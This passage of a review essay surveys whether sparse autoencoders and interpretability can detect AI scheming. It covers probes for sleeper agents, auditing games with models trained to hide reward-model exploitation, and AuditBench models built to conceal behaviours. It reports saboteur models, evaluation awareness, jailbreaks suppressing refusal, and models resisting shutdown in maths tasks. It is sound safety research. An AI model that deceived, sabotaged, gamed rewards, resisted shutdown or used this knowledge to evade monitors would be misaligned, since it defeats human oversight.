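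Another test is whether two SAEs trained on the same model find the same features. Marks reported an average similarity above 0.95 between SAEs trained from different random seeds, which set their starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across seeds on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. The older SAE design with a sparsity penalty was more stable than TopK, which may explain part of the difference, and the two measures aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses that any good method would find.

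Experiments on artificial data, where researchers choose the true features, also show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Recovery depends heavily on the setup. In another artificial experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't directly check how many an SAE has recovered.

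Features can also miss cases that their labels seem to cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model examples of text that activated a feature, had it write similar text, and checked whether the feature responded. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters judged the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be nearly as similar to the examples as real activating texts were. Features in larger dictionaries responded less often on average. One known cause of missed cases is that a specialised feature activates in place of a general one, as when a "maths" feature doesn't activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature is already active. Researchers who monitored only the general feature would miss those cases.

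### Can rough understanding beat a probe?

SAEs may still have practical uses. Marks thought most interpretability researchers weren't counting on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, and he proposed a use that required much less. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a statement as true, and the model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this". If the two features match on every example that people can label, a probe trained on those labels might learn either one. Researchers with a rough idea of what the features do could accept a statement only if both are active, or discard the one that seems to depend on social reasoning.

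Greenblatt found the idea reasonable but asked where the extra information would come from. He argued that researchers can just train a probe if a vague notion of truth is good enough, and otherwise need to understand the features precisely enough to choose the right one. He could imagine finding 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the others. He also suggested training several distinct truth probes and then using SAE features to see what each probe depends on. Marks hadn't considered this and said it would be very exciting if it worked.

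### SHIFT

Marks later tested a version of the idea on a simpler problem, and thanked Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda, among others, for earlier discussions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels did not separate profession from gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

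SHIFT first estimates which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. A person then judges whether each one is relevant to the task. For Pythia-70M, the researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set these 55 features to zero and could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. For comparison, they tried concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier's only inputs are measures of how similar the activations are to a list of chosen concepts.

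The table shows how often each classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender columns.

| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
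| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no such data. Removing random features had almost no effect. The researchers gave up on a version that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. These results are good evidence that the features were more useful than neurons, and that an incomplete explanation can sometimes be enough.

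The task turned out to be easier than it looked, since deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks conceded that this reduced confidence in SHIFT's chances on harder problems, but still thought the underlying argument was sound because few other methods can remove an unwanted signal when no labelled data isolates it. A commenter doubted that this situation would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Both points seem right, though limited. Word deletion doesn't solve Marks's original problem, because nobody can delete "what humans believe" from a statement the way they can delete "she" from a biography. But success with gender and profession is not much evidence that SHIFT would solve it.

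Researchers also turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs, one of the two tests that Chanin advised them to abandon. When the benchmark removed many features at once, its scores tended to be worse for SAEs known to be better. This counts against the benchmark more than against SHIFT itself, because the benchmark selects features automatically, while SHIFT relies on a person's judgement.

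### Comparisons with ordinary probes

In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a more direct challenge, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues including Nanda and Shah. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They tested this on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

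The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE-based ones did worse. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. The result seriously undermines the hope that interpretable features generalise better. It is less relevant to Marks's proposal, because the team had labelled examples of what it wanted to detect, while Marks was concerned with cases where such labels are ambiguous.

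In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for an advantage from SAEs in harder conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had really wanted SAEs to win, but the early advantage repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

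Lamsiyah and colleagues found that the results of such comparisons often depend on the alternative chosen. Some favourable results come from comparing SAEs with a classifier that reads only the last token's activations, and the SAEs' advantage shrinks when the alternative can use the whole text. The gap was clearer in steering a model's output into a chosen language, where a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. However, the two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

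They advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. An SAE is more attractive when researchers want to discover something they had no reason to look for, or to reuse one set of features for many questions. The base64 features are an example of such a discovery, because hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for base64 that contains ordinary text. Marks has been content to treat SAEs as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. That is enough to suggest hypotheses, but an SAE can easily miss things, since one trained from another seed might have produced a different list of features.

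## Could interpretability catch deception or explain practical behaviour?

Suggesting hypotheses is much easier than showing that a model isn't scheming. In the dialogue, Greenblatt argued that mechanistic interpretability would struggle to provide strong evidence against scheming even if it improved a lot.

### Why ruling out scheming is hard

If researchers leave most of a model unexplained, any unexplained component could be part of the scheming. Greenblatt didn't think a complete explanation would rule out scheming either. Even if researchers turned a whole model into a huge program with readable variables, and every line made sense on its own, the lines could combine in a way nobody foresaw. For example, one part might estimate whether anyone will review a piece of code, which helps determine how many comments the model writes. Another might set how much care the model takes over security.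 If the estimate also influences that care, perhaps through a long chain of other variables, the model will write insecure code when it predicts no review. Greenblatt made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organisation, but thought a real model was very unlikely to have one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of the problem, makes the same point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants pieces that are independent as well as simple, because simple pieces can still "conspire". Individual neurons aren't independent, since their behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons.

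Greenblatt therefore thought it unlikely that interpretability would ever lead him to update against scheming by more than a factor of ten. A factor of ten means that a clean result is ten times as likely from an honest model as from a schemer. If 200 of 1,000 models are schemers, and an audit clears 20 of them along with all 800 honest models, a cleared model has a 20 in 820 chance of being a schemer. The audit has lowered the probability from 20% to about 2.4%. Lowering it from 20% to 0.1% would take a factor of about 250. Greenblatt didn't derive the figure of ten. An update of that size would still be valuable alongside other evidence, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to trust a model that could do enormous damage.

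Nanda was also pessimistic about enumerative safety and guessed that any list of features would need to meet a standard of roughly 99.9%. Shlegeris doubted there was a single threshold and thought the interesting question was how much the evidence for safety grows as researchers explain more of the features.

Roger Dearnaley suggested in the comments that examining a random sample of a model's circuits might be enough. If at least 1% of them differ noticeably from those of an honest model, researchers could expect to find one by examining several hundred. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to about 3% if only one circuit in 10,000 differs. Researchers would also have to recognise a scheming circuit, for example because it depends on a signal that switches the model into a "deceitful mode", and Greenblatt's readable program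 might contain no such circuit.

Dearnaley also suggested using stories about human liars to find the mechanism. A model has to learn how liars behave to predict such stories. If it uses the same mechanism for its own scheming, researchers could activate the mechanism with the stories, locate it and trace what it affects. A separate copy used only for the model's own scheming would be harder to find, and Dearnaley thought researchers might have to inspect many saved versions of the model from different stages of training.

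In Greenblatt's view, finding evidence of scheming could be much easier than ruling it out. Mechanistic work might lead researchers to an input that makes the model try to take over. They could then run the model on that input and watch what it does, without explaining anything else about the model. Other techniques that use a model's internals might also find such inputs, so mechanistic interpretability would have to compete with them.

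### Artificial schemers and simple probes

Researchers can't easily check whether their tools detect scheming without a schemer to test them on. They usually substitute a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a bad property. Greenblatt worried that its internals might be quite different from those of a model that became a schemer naturally. Shlegeris thought that choosing which methods the builders may use posed a dilemma. If they may use only certain methods, such as training on examples of bad behaviour, the model organism may be much easier to detect than a real schemer. If they may use any method, they can train it to defeat the detection tools, including tools that would have caught a real schemer.

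Habryka suggested a more modest use, in which researchers ask a model an innocuous question that might bear on escaping human control and check whether neurons associated with murder and deception become active. This would miss most deception, but it could catch obvious cases that don't appear in the model's written reasoning, and serve as a warning. Shlegeris thought simpler approaches, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to work. Greenblatt would train a probe for murder and deception, which doesn't require finding the right neuron or feature. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first. He would trust an SAE feature somewhat more if he could find one, but he expected deception to split into many subtler features that shade into ordinary social reasoning.

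Probes have since done well on artificial cases. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested them on models trained to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. A probe trained on little more than a model's "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous predicted almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that naturally arising deception might not be so easy to detect, which is one side of Shlegeris's dilemma. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95–99% of a larger model's deceptive responses with a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, but they didn't consider it a robust defence.

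These results don't show that looking inside the model was necessary. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) tested this by comparing a monitor that read only the text with one that also saw a deception probe's output. They called the improvement weak but encouraging.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a more demanding test. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why it did so. It also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggests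 that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The best team used SAEs. It gave the model text about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features and found one for reward-model errors. That feature led the team to the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

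The researchers were astonished at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted information the model had learned but would not reveal. They then used the same text to search the training data for passages with similar meanings, and this ordinary search found the documents just as well. SAEs did better than the search when the researchers started from the omelette recipe. The search only found more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

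On the search that won the game, SAEs tied with a method that doesn't look inside the model, and they beat it on the omelette example. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice. The model had also read documents that spelled out the answer, which real misaligned models may not have done. Some purely behavioural methods also gave useful clues. For example, when the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, its imaginary user sometimes asked revealing questions.

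### Repeating the audits with AI agents

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI agents that can play repeatedly. One agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and search of the training data were both key to solving it, so again neither method was clearly better. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, which makes its scores less reliable.

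*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed making this the field's measure of progress. Researchers would give an auditing agent a new tool and see whether the agent won more of a standard set of games. Marks said it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from model organisms, since researchers might develop methods that work only on them. He also suggested testing whether agents could rediscover problems that had arisen naturally, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

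Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but said in a comment on Marks's post that current models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes behavioural tests very powerful. He didn't expect such tests to work on the models that worried him most. If he is right, today's comparisons may underestimate the value of looking inside models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) carried out much of Marks's plan. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50% without examining the models' internals. They had another model write many varied prompts and showed the agent all the responses.

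Interpretability tools helped mainly on easier models. The best tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, it raised the agent's success rate at detecting opposition to regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs helped less overall, but in one case they led the agent to this behaviour when conversation never had. They showed that features for AI governance were unusually active on generic prompts. Even with useful evidence, agents didn't always reach the correct answer, because they often stopped using a good tool too soon or couldn't pick out the relevant features from a long list.

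Methods that don't use a model's internals therefore did better on average, though interpretability did better on particular behaviours. The researchers had trained the models to resist confessing but not to evade interpretability tools, so this test is on the easy side of Shlegeris's dilemma.

### Real schemers and real releases

Researchers could get around this dilemma by studying real schemers once they exist. In *Prospects for studying actual schemers* (September 2025), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued that current models trained to resemble schemers aren't similar enough to real ones to provide compelling evidence. But a real schemer would try to avoid being caught or studied, and might deliberately do badly in experiments. The post doesn't test interpretability against other methods, and it implies that a convincing test may have to wait until real schemers exist.

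Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour, and a human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The audit relied on behaviour, so it doesn't show whether interpretability would have done better or worse. The saboteurs also made little effort to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic.

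Internals have been more useful for dealing with a different problem. Models often recognise when they are being tested, and may behave well only for that reason. Telling a model that the situation is real may not change this. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers instead changed its activations to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. Nanda (2025) gives this as a leading example of useful work with internals in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new direction. It also supports the Redwood researchers' preference for simple methods, because simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, worked better than more complex techniques.

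### Refusals

Near the end of the dialogue, Nanda listed practical questions for his trainees to investigate: why a model refuses a request, falls for a jailbreak or makes up facts, whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and whether it plans. Shlegeris said he would be "shocked and very impressed" if any of these projects succeeded by his standard, which no interpretability work had ever met on a model trained for a real task. Nanda asked about an explanation that was only 20–60% complete but had some practical use. Greenblatt would welcome the practical use if researchers seriously compared it with other methods, but he wouldn't count the partial explanation itself as much evidence.

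Greenblatt wanted an explanation of refusals that allowed strong predictions. For instance, researchers might use it to construct a request that looks completely innocent but makes the model refuse. He thought strong results here would probably be the best in interpretability so far. Nanda planned to start with Llama 2 7B Chat, change single words in requests, such as "bomb" to "carrot", and find the components that responded to the change. He would then train SAEs on the most important components and hope for interpretable features.

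Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso published *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat* a week later. Their larger study with Nanda and others, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, refusal depended largely on one direction in the activations. Strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless requests. The researchers also found that one kind of jailbreak text weakens this direction, which partly answers Nanda's question about jailbreaks.

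This is probably the clearest success on Nanda's list. The finding let researchers predict how a change inside the model would affect its behaviour, and the prediction held across many models. But the researchers found the direction with a simple method close to probing, rather than by building up an explanation from heads and neurons, and they didn't produce the innocent-looking requests that Greenblatt had asked for. Later work found several independent directions that affect refusal, so "a single direction" was too simple. The study is good evidence that using a model's internals is worthwhile, but weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability as Greenblatt defined it.

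### Planning, made-up facts and written reasoning

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which replace parts of the model with more interpretable features and trace how these influence one another on a single prompt. They said the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are selected successes.

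In their best-known example, a model was writing a rhyming poem. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line differently. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme, and readers couldn't tell from the finished poem alone when it chose the word. Greenblatt had wanted to predict which search-like mathematical problems a strong model can solve, and this result falls short of that.

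The study also suggested how the model comes to make up some facts. Features for not knowing the answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, so the model may answer when a name is familiar even if it lacks the relevant fact. The researchers made the model invent facts about an unknown person by changing these features. They didn't test whether understanding this mechanism helps detect or prevent invented answers better than other methods do, so the result meets only part of Greenblatt's standard.

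The researchers also gave the model a hard calculation and a suggested answer. In its written reasoning, the model appeared to work through the problem, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Simpler experiments can expose similar problems. In one that Nanda described in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, researchers asked models which of two elements has the larger atomic number, then asked again with the elements in reverse order. Models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and justified both. This test needs no access to the models' internals, but it can't show what happened inside them.

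### Nanda's pragmatic turn

By then, Nanda had become less hopeful about reaching certainty. In May, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer of defence among several. One commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that it was deceptive, and noted that interpretability doesn't obviously help with safely using a model already known to scheme.

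In the interview, Nanda said he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success and now saw a high chance that it would be a moderate one. On 80,000 Hours he also called himself "a big convert to probes". He gave one example that Shlegeris could have used. Some models had resisted being shut down while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. A colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they were treating the task as something they had to finish. When the researchers told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. The team ended the project there without using any interpretability tools.

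That December, the Google DeepMind team turned this experience into a general approach in its pragmatic statement, judging progress by practical tasks. Similar ideas had already drawn objections. In August, Richard Ngo had told Marks that bad measures are worse than none, and that new researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of improving scores that someone else designed. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought his was a good one. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. In a later comment on the dialogue, TristanTrim worried that researchers who pursue useful tasks might learn to adjust models' behaviour without noticing how much they were missing. Nanda replied that the tasks are only a way to find out which ideas work.

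Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study of GPT-4's activations, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He argued that such an understanding is most valuable when several explanations fit the same behaviour, as they do when a model may be scheming. This is a good reason to pursue it, but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it in time. Greenblatt's case for subsidising a young field also still applies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate research programmes. They say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.
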